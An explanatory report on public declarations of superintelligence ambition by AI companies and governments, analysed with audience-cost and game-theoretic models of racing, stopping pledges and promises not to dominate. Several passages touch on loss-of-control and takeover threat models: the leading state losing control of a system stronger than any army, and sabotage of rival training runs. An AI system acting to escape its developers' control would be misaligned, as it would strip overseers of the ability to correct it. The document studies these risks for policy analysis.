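# Public declarations of superintelligence ambition as commitment devices in AI races

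## What has been declared, and how a public statement could bind

Since 2024, the heads of several AI companies and the president of the United States have announced that they mean to build superintelligence or to win the race for advanced AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A declaration of superintelligence ambition, or declaration for short, is a public statement of intent to build superintelligence or to win the race to it. Scholars of international relations have long asked whether leaders who commit in public find it harder to change course afterwards. If they do, and if the same holds in AI races, a company or government that has made a declaration may face a penalty for slowing down later, even if it comes to think that slowing down is wise. The same mechanism might make a promise of restraint believable.

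At an AI summit in Washington on July 23, 2025, Donald Trump said of the AI race, "I'm here today to declare that America is going to win it," in a passage that the White House posted on its website. The next line, which appears in the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*, was "we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us." If the same government later wanted to agree with China on a slower pace, its opponents would have the speech on film. Would going back on it hurt the president, and who would punish him?

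### The declarations

The clearest company declaration came from Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024) dates the announcement to June 19, 2024. The founders wrote that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." They planned to make the technology more capable "as fast as possible", provided that safety "always remains ahead."

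Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made several public declarations about superintelligence, in shifting terms. In September 2024 he wrote in a blog post that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). In January 2025 he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) and was starting to aim past it, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word." In June 2025 he wrote more firmly in *The Gentle Singularity* that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company."

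In a letter of July 30, 2025, titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and that Meta's vision was to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

The first comparable Chinese statement came on September 24, 2025, when Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the keynote at the company's Apsara conference in Hangzhou. Wu described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence: AI that learns from humans, AI that assists them by acting in the world, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he also described a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion)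 on AI infrastructure, "with more to follow." In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the technology writer afraw (2025) called the speech the first serious promotion of artificial superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

Microsoft, unlike the others, rejected racing in its declaration. On November 6, 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team and what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that "we reject narratives about a race to AGI" and that Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits." But a speaker does not fully control which commitment the audience takes away. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*,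 and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, both described Microsoft as joining a race, though Albergotti added that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

A month later Suleyman went further, pledging in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us." The pledge applies "until we can prove that it will remain safe." Suleyman thought everyone should agree to this and called it a novel position in the industry.

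The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) in the same month as the summit speech. Its introduction, signed by three senior officials, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." One of the three, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, was more emphatic in the White House (2025) press release: "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable." The introduction describes the prize as global dominance in AI and does not use the word superintelligence. Unlike the companies, which have mostly declared what they will build, the American government has declared that it will win. The analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted by afraw, observes that China's national "AI+" policy does not present AGI as the driver of change and pays fairly little attention to frontier development. The Chinese government may therefore not have declared that it is in the same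 race.

Altman's tone had changed by July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast, meaning the threshold where AI surpasses humans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote much the same on X. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, arguing that AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself. Whoever was right, claiming to have reached the singularity does not commit the speaker to any further action. Two months later, Altman was among the AI executives who backed a call to slow down.

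### How much each statement pins down

These statements differ a great deal in how easily anyone could catch the speaker breaking them. The table sorts them by content.

| What the speaker stated | Example | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| An aim | Altman, January 2025: OpenAI turns towards superintelligence | Giving up the aim in public; slow progress would not count |
| A date | Altman, September 2024: possible in "a few thousand days" | Almost nothing, since it is a hedged forecast |
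| A sum of money | Wu, September 2025: 380 billion yuan over three years | Spending visibly less by the end of the period |
| A promise to come first | Trump, July 2025: America will win | A rival clearly ahead, if people agree on where the finish is |
| A condition for stopping | Suleyman, December 2025: no further work on a system that could run away | Carrying on without proof that the system will remain safe |

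Most of the company texts are in the top row. A company that states an aim without a deadline is hard to catch breaking it, because it can slow down and still say it is on the way. The dates add less than they seem to. "A few thousand" days could mean two thousand, which is about five and a half years, or four thousand, which is about eleven, and Altman only called the outcome possible. *The Gentle Singularity* gives nearer dates (systems with novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027) but qualifies them with "will likely" and "may."

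The spending pledge is easier to check because Wu named an amount and a period. Wu also expected the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centers to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, which outsiders can also compare with what happens. But these are commitments to build infrastructure, which Alibaba can rent to customers whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so the company could spend the money as promised and still quietly drop the ambition.

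Only the American government promised to come first. None of the executives quoted above did, although Safe Superintelligence Inc. described itself as the first lab devoted solely to superintelligence. The government's promise sounds binding, and *Trump on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that the president said in his July speech he would do "whatever it takes" to lead the world. But the promise has no clear endpoint. The Action Plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race, in which everyone could see the Moon landing. Dominance in AI has no equivalent event, so a president could in principle announce that America has won and then slow down. Foreign governments could equally conclude that the race never ends.

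Several company declarations also include terms that would let the company slow down without breaking its word. The founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc. said safety must always remain ahead, so they could slow down and say they were keeping their promise. Altman proposed solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want over the long term) before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and a pause to work on alignment would roughly fit that order. Suleyman's condition is the only one in the table that specifies when to stop, but Microsoft would judge for itself whether the proof was good enough. The company's broader message was also mixed, since the essay in which Suleyman rejected the race includes the sentence "We should celebrate and accelerate technology."

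Political declarations therefore leave the fewest ways to back out. Calling an ambition "non-negotiable" leaves little room to claim later that slowing down was the plan all along.

### What could make a statement bind

A commitment device is a step someone takes now that penalizes or prevents a later change of course. Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon in spring but doubts her willpower. If she mentions the plan to a stranger on a train, the remark is cheap talk because she loses nothing by making it or by giving up later, and the stranger learns little from it. She could instead tell everyone at work and collect sponsorship for a charity, knowing she would have to face them if she dropped out. The embarrassment would be an audience cost, a penalty that onlookers impose only if someone breaks a public commitment. She ties her hands by exposing herself to this penalty on purpose.

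She can instead pay a coach in advance, with no refund. Economists call this a sunk cost because she can't recover the money whether or not she runs. The payment shows her colleagues that she was serious on the day she paid, since someone who didn't intend to run would not have spent the money. But it gives her no new reason to run later, unless the coaching has made running easier.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, uses the same distinctions. It defines a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe the United States will uphold, and gives public commitments as the typical case of tying hands. The paper is about a promise not to use powerful AI to destroy other countries, not a promise to build it slowly or not at all, but the same logic of costs applies to both.

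Their example of a costly signal is a government that mobilizes troops in a crisis. Mobilizing shows resolve because it is expensive, and it also leaves the government better prepared to fight. Spending on AI has both effects. Fortune (2025) listed the money behind Zuckerberg's letter: a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI to bring in its founder, Alexandr Wang, as leader of the effort, offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at rival firms, and tens of billions a year for infrastructure. This is strong evidence that Meta meant what the letter said at the time. Once the researchers are on the payroll and the data centers are running, continuing is also cheaper than starting from nothing would have been. Some of the pressure to race may thus come from the spending rather than from anything Zuckerberg wrote, and any test of whether declarations bind has to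 separate the two. The spending is also less of a sacrifice than the sums suggest, because data centers have other uses.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. is in one respect more tightly bound to its stated goal than Meta is, because it has no other product. Meta could drop superintelligence and go on selling advertising. Safe Superintelligence put the goal in its name and told its investors it would make nothing else, so if it dropped that goal, it would have to explain what the company was for.

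### Who is listening

An audience cost requires an audience that can act when the speaker backs down. The classic theory, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in the 1990s, concerns a leader who threatens another state in a crisis and then backs down in front of voters. Such a threat usually has a clear object and a short time frame, but a company's declaration has neither. Companies have no voters, but their investors can sell and their staff can leave. Customers, regulators and rival firms are also listening.

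Investors are the most obvious group that might punish a company for retreating from a declared goal. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Alibaba's shares rose more than 9 percent after the Apsara announcements. This is only suggestive evidence, because Alibaba also announced seven new models, new cloud regions and a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, and nobody knows how much of the rise was due to Wu's talk of superintelligence. Staff may matter as much as investors. Suleyman's essay ends by inviting researchers to apply, and the founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc. offered recruits the chance to do their life's work. People who joined to pursue superintelligence would have grounds to complain if the goal changed, and could leave for competitors willing to hire them.

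Other audiences might instead push a company toward caution. Suleyman told Bloomberg that 90 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 rely on Microsoft for email and everyday software, and that the firm had earned their trust by being careful. Customers like these may be more upset by recklessness than by delay. Regulators can act against misleading claims to consumers or investors, though a statement as vague as "we are a superintelligence research company" gives them little basis for doing so.

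A government's audiences are its voters, its political and business elites, its allies and its adversaries. Foreigners usually penalize a broken promise by not believing the next one, which is called a reputation cost. In the Action Plan, the White House set out to have allies build on American technology, and some allies might take a slowdown as a reason to use another country's. Adversaries also listen to companies. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Chinese military researchers treated that private laboratory's achievements as an extension of American state power. If officials in Beijing read Altman or Zuckerberg the same way, a blog post could shape China's plans even if no American official had spoken.

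### Three claims about what declarations do

The most worrying claim is that declarations lock speakers into racing. Speakers who have promised superintelligence to investors and recruits, or victory to voters, would lose too much by slowing down, and rivals who saw this would speed up. The claim holds only if some audience would notice a retreat, object to it, and be able to punish it severely enough to change the speaker's decision. Speakers may have made their declarations because they already wanted to race, so the fact that they kept racing afterward does not show that the declarations bound them.

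Altman's record offers some support for the opposing claim that declarations are cheap talk. The Washington Times (2025) noted that he published his thoughts on superintelligence on a personal blog and social media, not on OpenAI's website. It also noted that in January 2025, shortly after announcing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he wrote on X that the online hype was out of control and that the company had not built AGI and was not about to deploy it. He faced no obvious penalty. But lowering expectations for the next few months is a small retreat, and Altman never gave up the aim. A harder test would be whether a company that abandoned the goal, or a president who conceded the race, was penalized.

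The remaining claim is that speakers could use the same mechanism to bind themselves to restraint, as Suleyman tried to do with his condition for stopping. This requires audience costs to be real. If all declarations are cheap talk, so are promises to hold back, until someone attaches a penalty to them by other means. Even if declarations lock speakers into racing, a promise of restraint binds only if the people who would be angry to see it broken have some power over the speaker. The shareholder who would sell on news of a slowdown may be delighted when a company breaks a promise to go slowly, and voters who want to beat China may forgive a president for the same thing.

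## Models of a declaration that locks a competitor into racing

Political scientists have modeled how the penalty for backing down can lock a leader into a threat of war. How well these models apply to AI depends on what each side could gain or lose from the race, and writers on AI disagree about that.

### Escalating in front of an audience

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes to outlast the other. Two states want the same prize, and at every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost that grows as the public confrontation goes on.

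*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models a dispute between two leaders over a prize. If one quits, the other gets the prize and the quitter incurs an audience cost. If either attacks, both get a war, which is worse for each than staying out of the dispute. Suppose each leader would lose 12 in a war, and the audience cost of backing down rises by 3 a week for the first leader and by 2 a week for the second. After four weeks, the first leader would lose as much by retreating as by fighting, and from then on will not retreat. The second reaches that point after six weeks. If both know these numbers, the second leader knows from the start that the first will hold out longer and that waiting gains nothing. The second therefore gives way immediately, and the first gets the prize without any loss.

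In Fearon's full model, neither leader knows at first how much the other fears war, but each learns more as the crisis continues. A leader who dreads war drops out early, before the audience cost has grown, so each further week of standing firm is evidence that a leader is willing to fight. Fearon found that once a crisis has begun, observable military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down. The leader who faces the stronger audience is less likely to do so. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

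The worry about lock-in comes from Fearon's model, in which a leader who at first prefers retreat to war can, after enough public escalation, rationally prefer war. Something similar could happen to an AI company that repeats its declaration for years, since each repetition may help it raise more money and hire more people. But the parallel is loose. Fearon's leaders demand that a rival concede, whereas a company that says it will build superintelligence demands nothing of anyone. The company may also have a reason to slow down that comes from the technology, such as a model that its own staff find dangerous. An audience might forgive that more easily than a retreat under pressure from a rival, but Fearon's model doesn't distinguish between the two.

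### Tying hands and sinking costs

Three years later, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compared tying hands with sinking costs, the two kinds of costly signal in the marathon example. Lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, show the difference with small numbers. A challenger gets 0 if he leaves things as they are, 10 if the other side gives in, and −10 if he gives in himself. War is worth −1 to a tough challenger and −12 to a weak one. Only the challenger knows which type he is.

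Suppose first that the challenger can mobilize his army, which lowers his payoff by 5 if he is tough and by 11 if he is weak. A weak challenger would end up with −1 even if the defender gave in immediately, so he does not mobilize. A tough one would end up with 5, so he does. The defender can work this out and gives in when he sees the challenger mobilize. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types send different signals. Mobilizing does not change anyone's preference between fighting and giving in, however. A weak challenger who had somehow mobilized would still rather give in (−21) than fight (−23).

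Now suppose he can publicly promise not to back down, and breaking that promise would lower his payoff by 6. Giving in is now worth −16 to him, while war is still worth −12. The weak challenger would now rather fight, so the promise alone has made him as dangerous as a tough one.

Fearon's first main result is that, in equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. If they create or incur costs, they respond when challenged. The second is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. They do better because a leader who ties his hands incurs no cost from the signal if the rival yields or if he follows through, while a sunk cost is lost in every case. The risk of war is greater because some rivals do not yield, and a leader who has tied his hands is then unable to retreat.

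Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff. Part of the explanation is that a signal prevents bluffing only if sending it hurts a bluffer enough. If mobilizing lowers a weak challenger's payoff by 7 instead of 11 in Slantchev's example, a successful bluff leaves him 3 ahead, and bluffing becomes possible again. In the equilibrium with bluffing, the signal still reduces how often the defender resists, from half the time to 15 percent, and makes war about a third as likely.

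Many real signals, such as mobilization, both sink costs and tie hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) puts both effects into one model and finds that bluffing can then occur in equilibrium. In this model, two states can also each arm enough to commit themselves to fighting but not enough to make the other back off, so both prefer war to giving in.

Building data centers can both discourage rivals and give a company more reason to keep racing, even without long-term contracts that oblige it to keep paying for them. Rivals therefore cannot be sure whether a company is building because it is determined to reach superintelligence or because it wants to look determined. If two companies each build to discourage the other, both may end up with more reason to continue than they had at the start, whatever their executives said in public.

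### A race with one declared player

The military models assume that a leader who is locked in will fight. A simple example can show how being locked in affects an AI race. Two players, A and B, each decide whether to stop or to race towards superintelligence. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

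If B stops, A gets 6 by stopping and 5 by racing, so A stops. If B races, A gets 2 by stopping and 4 by racing, so A races. The same holds for B. Stopping together and racing together are therefore both stable, because neither player gains by switching alone, though both would prefer to stop together.

Suppose A has declared in public that it will win the race, and would now incur an audience cost *a* if it stopped. Stopping alongside B is then worth 6 − *a* to A, and racing alone is still worth 5, so once *a* exceeds 1, A races whatever B does. B can see this and races too, because racing against A gives it 4 and stopping alone gives it 2. Both get 4 instead of 6, although B declared nothing. A never incurs the audience cost, because it keeps racing. An outsider looking for evidence of audience costs would therefore find no angry investors or voters, and might wrongly conclude that the declaration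 had no effect.

A penalty too small to lock anyone into racing can still prevent a mutual stop if the players trust each other only moderately. Without a declaration, A should stop if it thinks B will stop with a probability above two thirds. With a declaration that carries a penalty of 0.5, that probability must be above five sixths.

If racing alone is worth 7 instead of 5, A prefers to race whether B stops (7 against 6) or races (4 against 2). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. Both players race even without a declaration, so adding a penalty for stopping doesn't change the outcome.

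Whether a declaration locks anyone in therefore depends on which of the two games the race more closely resembles. The first game also does not explain why A would make the declaration, since it turns a possible 6 into a certain 4. A might have expected a race anyway, or the people speaking for A might have gained funding, recruits or votes from the declaration itself, and the table leaves out such gains.

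### The dispute over what racing is worth

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is like the first game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals) and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that, if so, a rival might go to war to stop the project, the winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever did control it might overthrow democracy at home, which makes racing alone much worse than mutual restraint.

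Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one that stopped (their printed table has the last two reversed, but their argument requires this order). With these numbers, an audience cost for stopping would have to exceed 8 to break up a mutual stop, compared with 1 in the example above. They call a public statement a relatively weak commitment device, and doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They are writing about promises to cooperate, but if they are right, declarations of ambition should be weak too, and a government that came to see the danger could still break its word.

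This depends on governments seeing the danger as Katzke and Futerman do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead treat the perceived cost of losing control as a variable. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The other variables are the size of the frontrunner's lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Together, the variables determine which of four situations the states are in. The last column of the table shows how the reasoning of the race example applies to each.

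| Situation | What the states do | What a large audience cost for stopping could change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, since catastrophe outweighs any gain | The declared state might race alone |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both might race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | A declared frontrunner might race too |
| Preemption | Both race | Nothing |

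Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide the race. It becomes less likely if the winner gains less, or if the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing as governments and the public take loss of control more seriously. If so, declarations could matter more in future. A state that would race anyway gives up nothing by promising to, but the promise may make it harder to stop racing if its view of the risk later changes.

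*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) implies different payoffs. It argues that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would face sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation of the leading powers. In the example, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone, perhaps from 7 to well below 6, and makes stopping alone less dangerous because the state that stopped can still disrupt the other. States then hold back because they fear attack, and the paper expresses little confidence in voluntary pauses by industry. Alexandr Wang, one of its authors, was leading Meta's superintelligence effort within months.

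All of the models assume that superintelligence could be decisive. They differ on whether the leading state could control what it builds and whether its rivals would let it finish. Nobody has observed either, so nobody can determine the true payoffs from evidence. Whether a declaration can lock a competitor into racing will therefore depend on what each government believes the payoffs are.

### Whether a rival gives up or speeds up

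In the race example, B speeds up because racing against a committed opponent (4) is better than stopping alone (2). Suppose instead that a mutual race is so dangerous that it is worth only 1 to each. If A is locked in, B now prefers to stop and take 2. If racing alone is worth 7, A gains by declaring. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, since the other must then swerve or crash.

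A rival gives up if it prefers coming second to a mutual race, believes that the other side cannot stop, and is itself free to stop. If A and B have both declared and both face large penalties, neither can stop, and both get a payoff of 1.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, found signs that countries avoid starting military disputes with opponents whose audience costs are high. They also argue that a country may accept a large audience cost for backing down if it expects the peace that follows to last, but not if it expects the peace to collapse soon. A company or government bound by a declaration would likewise have more reason to accept criticism for a lasting joint slowdown than for a pause of a few months.

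Özyurt changed Fearon's 1994 model only by adding stubborn leaders, who have their own reasons for never backing down. Ordinary leaders can then bluff by imitating them. The leader whose audience costs rise more slowly is more likely to back down at any given moment, so if that leader holds out for a while, the rival has more reason to think the stubbornness is real. This reputation for stubbornness can outweigh the benefit of a demanding audience when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or when stubborn leaders are common to begin with.

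The speeding-up response has already appeared in political argument about AI. After the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a one-sided American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues recount that the think tank supported its argument by pointing to the superintelligence roadmap announced by Eddie Wu, an executive at the Chinese company Alibaba. This is one think tank's argument, and it does not show that the American government changed its plans.

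Wu's declaration could have this effect whether or not anyone in China would punish Alibaba for retreating. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America holds back. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building at 5 percent. A speech that raises the estimate from 5 to 20 percent can therefore restart a race, even if the speaker could abandon the plan the next day without penalty.

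Sabotage is a third possible response. Katzke and Futerman note that advocates of an American lead have published statements that give China and Russia reason to feel threatened. One is the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. In the view of Hendrycks and colleagues, a credible declaration of intent to dominate would provoke an attack that a quieter project might avoid.

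### How large the penalty has to be

If a speaker wants a rival to give up, the declaration has to persuade that rival. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) worked out how large an audience cost this takes. In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger may try to seize. The challenger does not know whether the defender is resolved, meaning willing to fight for it. Some challengers want the prize so badly that they attack even when they are sure the defender will fight.

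In one numerical case, the prize is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender, and two challengers in five would stay away if they expected a fight. An unresolved defender who bluffs therefore saves the prize two times in five, for an average gain of 0.32. A resolved defender who wants to stand out through a sunk cost, which the paper calls burning money, must burn at least 0.32 so that bluffers gain nothing by imitating it. An audience cost must be larger because a bluffer incurs it only when a challenger attacks, which happens three times in five. The penalty must therefore be 0.32 divided by three fifths, or about 0.53, though a resolved defender never incurs it.

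A large enough penalty for retreating can also make the unresolved defender fight. War is worth −1.02 to that defender in this case, so any penalty above 1.02 makes retreat worse than war. If two challengers in three would stay away, it would take a penalty of 1.6 to separate resolved defenders from unresolved ones. The unresolved defender does better by accepting a smaller penalty, still above 1.02, and fighting if challenged.

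In the model, a defender who can create a penalty large enough for one of these purposes does better with audience costs than by burning money, as Fearon had found. War is at least as likely with audience costs, and more likely when the penalty works by locking in defenders who would otherwise have conceded.

If the largest available penalty is too small, the unresolved defender bluffs. In the extreme case, every type of defender sends the same signal, which is called a pooling equilibrium. Challengers who would have left a resolved defender alone then attack because they suspect a bluff, and sometimes end up in a war. Raising the penalty slightly can then hurt the defender, because it deters no one and bluffers suffer more when a challenger attacks. For such cases, Sawada and colleagues propose that governments commit, by law or by automated system, to a rule that assigns a burdensome action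 to each level of resolve. They would do this before they know how resolved they will be. No government could then imitate a more resolved one, so the least burdensome visible action would be enough.

Company declarations look more like the case where the penalty for an empty claim is small. Companies with very different resources, and probably different degrees of determination, have announced the same goal, so a rival learns little from any one announcement. Vague declarations also bind weakly because the less often claims are tested, the larger the penalty must be to discourage empty ones, and a company that names an aim without a date rarely faces a test.

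The difficulty may be different between the United States and China. If neither would ever give up the race, even a small penalty makes a declaration believable, because a bluff gains nothing. But being believed doesn't help, because the rival will race regardless.

### What an audience cost requires

None of these models explains where the penalty comes from. An audience can punish a broken commitment only if it learns of the breach. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, ties audience costs to citizens' ability to find out whether a policy is good, either from politicians who may have reasons to mislead them or from news media that may be biased. A slowdown in AI is easier to hide than an army's withdrawal. A company could quietly move researchers and computing power from training its next model to safety work, and blame the late release on technical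 trouble.

The audience must also object to the broken commitment itself. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) requires that people think it worse to back down after a threat than to concede without ever having made one. Investors may sell their shares in any AI company that slows down, whether or not it had promised superintelligence. That would give the company a reason to keep racing, but it would not be an audience cost. The term *a* includes only the extra anger at a broken commitment. Survey experiments can measure this extra anger because researchers can vary whether the leader made the commitment.

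The audience also needs the power to punish the leader, which often requires coordination. Each person who would like to remove a leader is safe only if enough others join in. Weeks argues that elites in many dictatorships can coordinate in this way, so democracies have no significant advantage over most dictatorships in signaling resolve. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, which he did not control. The exceptions include dictators who control the security services and do not owe their position to anyone. Katzke and Futerman describe Xi Jinping's concentration of power as extreme. If they are right, a Chinese declaration might bind him less than an American one binds a president. A founder who holds a majority of a company's votes has little to fear from other shareholders, but investors and researchers who want to leave can do so without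 waiting for others to join them.

Weeks adds that foreigners must be able to see that the leader could face punishment. Rivals will not give up because of a penalty they do not know about, so this condition matters for the declaration's effect on them. It is less important for locking in the leader, who may fear colleagues whose power outsiders cannot see.

Finally, the speaker has to care about the punishment. A president who cannot run again may not mind losing voters, and a founder with a large fortune may not mind losing some of it. But the penalty can be small compared with a nation's survival and still work, though Katzke and Futerman's doubts about commitments might suggest otherwise, because audience costs fall on the speaker while the benefits of stopping go to everyone. A leader who expects to lose office for slowing down may keep racing even when the country would gain far more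 from a halt than the leader would lose.

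## Models of a promise to hold back

A company or government that wants to calm an AI race can promise not to build as fast as it could. It can also promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage against others if it ever gains one. A player that keeps the first promise may fall behind a rival that races on. Keeping the second requires no sacrifice for years, and a player will be tempted to break it only once it is so strong that hardly anyone could punish it for doing so.

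Political scientists call breaking a public promise not to do something "backing in," and failing to do what one said one would do "backing out." The audiences that might punish a retreat from a declaration could also punish backing in, but that penalty would discourage racing rather than stopping.

### A promise to build more slowly

In the harder version of the race example, a player gets 7 for racing alone, 6 if both stop, 4 if both race and 2 for stopping alone, so without a promise both players race.

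Suppose A has publicly pledged to stop and would incur a penalty *b* if it raced. If B stops, A gets 6 by stopping and 7 − *b* by racing, so A keeps the pledge if *b* exceeds 1. If B races, A gets 2 by stopping and 4 − *b* by racing, so A keeps the pledge only if *b* exceeds 2. The table gives the results for several kinds of pledge.

| Who has pledged | Penalty for racing | What happens | Payoffs (A, B) |
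|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Both race | 4, 4 |
| Only A | 1.5 | Both race, and A incurs the penalty | 2.5, 4 |
| Only A | 3 | A stops and B races | 2, 7 |
| Both, whatever the other does | 3 | Both stop | 6, 6 |
| Both, unless the other races | 3 | Both stop if they trust each other enough; otherwise both race | 6, 6 or 4, 4 |

A one-sided pledge by A leaves it worse off than no pledge. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is large, A keeps its word and gets 2, while B gets 7. If the penalty is 1.5, A would keep its word only if B stopped. But B does better by racing no matter what A does, so A races too and incurs the penalty. Suleyman's stopping pledge for Microsoft was one-sided in this sense.

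However, a penalty of 1.5 does better than a penalty of 3 if B has to choose first and A can see the choice. B knows that A will stop if B stops and race if B races, so B gets 6 by stopping and 4 by racing. With a penalty of 3, A would stop in either case, so B would race and get 7. But the smaller penalty works only if B cannot start again once A has stopped, and it is hard to see what would prevent a company from restarting a training run.

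If both players pledge, and each would incur a penalty of 3 for racing no matter what the other did, both stop. Each player has to believe that the other's penalty is real, but doesn't have to trust the other's intentions. If B's penalty turns out not to be real, A again gets a payoff of 2.

A pledge that lapses when the other side races protects against this. Each player then incurs the penalty only for racing while the other stops. With a penalty of 2, racing alone is worth 5, and the payoffs are the same as in the milder race example. Neither player is now tempted to exploit a rival who stops, but each may still fear that the rival will race, so A will stop only if it thinks the probability that B will stop is above two thirds. A penalty of 3 lowers that threshold to one half, and a penalty of 7 lowers it to one quarter. The lapse clause also weakens the pledge, because without it any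 penalty above 2 would make A stop whatever it expected B to do.

The clause also requires each side to notice quickly when the other races. Until A notices, it gets 2. A player who wants to race can also accuse the other of having started, so the audience needs a way to tell who started first. Patell and Guest think that making sure no secret data center is training an undisclosed system could require tracking large amounts of computing power across a country.

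### A promise not to use a decisive advantage

The second promise is mainly for governments to make. Patell and Guest study it for the case in which the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else. They worry that a rival may attack before then if it expects the United States to threaten its survival, which they call trampling. A promise by companies alone would not be enough, because the government could buy what it needs from them. In July 2025, the Defense Department's AI office announced awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

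Their model turns Fearon's 1997 model around, since a leading state tries to show restraint instead of resolve. The leading state is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive, in which case domination is worth V_D to it. Only the leading state knows which it is. The game then runs in three steps:

1. The leading state makes a public promise not to dominate, with a penalty *m* for breaking it.
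2. The rival sees the promise and either attacks at once, which costs each side *c*, or waits.
3. If the rival has waited, the leading state gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Domination would cost the rival V_B, which is more than *c*.

The table shows the payoffs when V_D is 10, *c* is 2 and V_B is 8.

| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
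|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks early | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| The leading state keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leading state breaks its promise | −*m* | 10 − *m* | −8 |

In the last step, an aggressive state compares 10 − *m* from breaking its promise with 0 from keeping it. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least 10, or in general at least V_D. The rival can work this out, so when it sees a promise with a penalty of 10 or more, it expects 0 from waiting and −2 from attacking, and it waits. When it sees no promise and expects domination, it attacks, because losing 2 is better than losing 8. Both types of leading state therefore make the promise and keep it.

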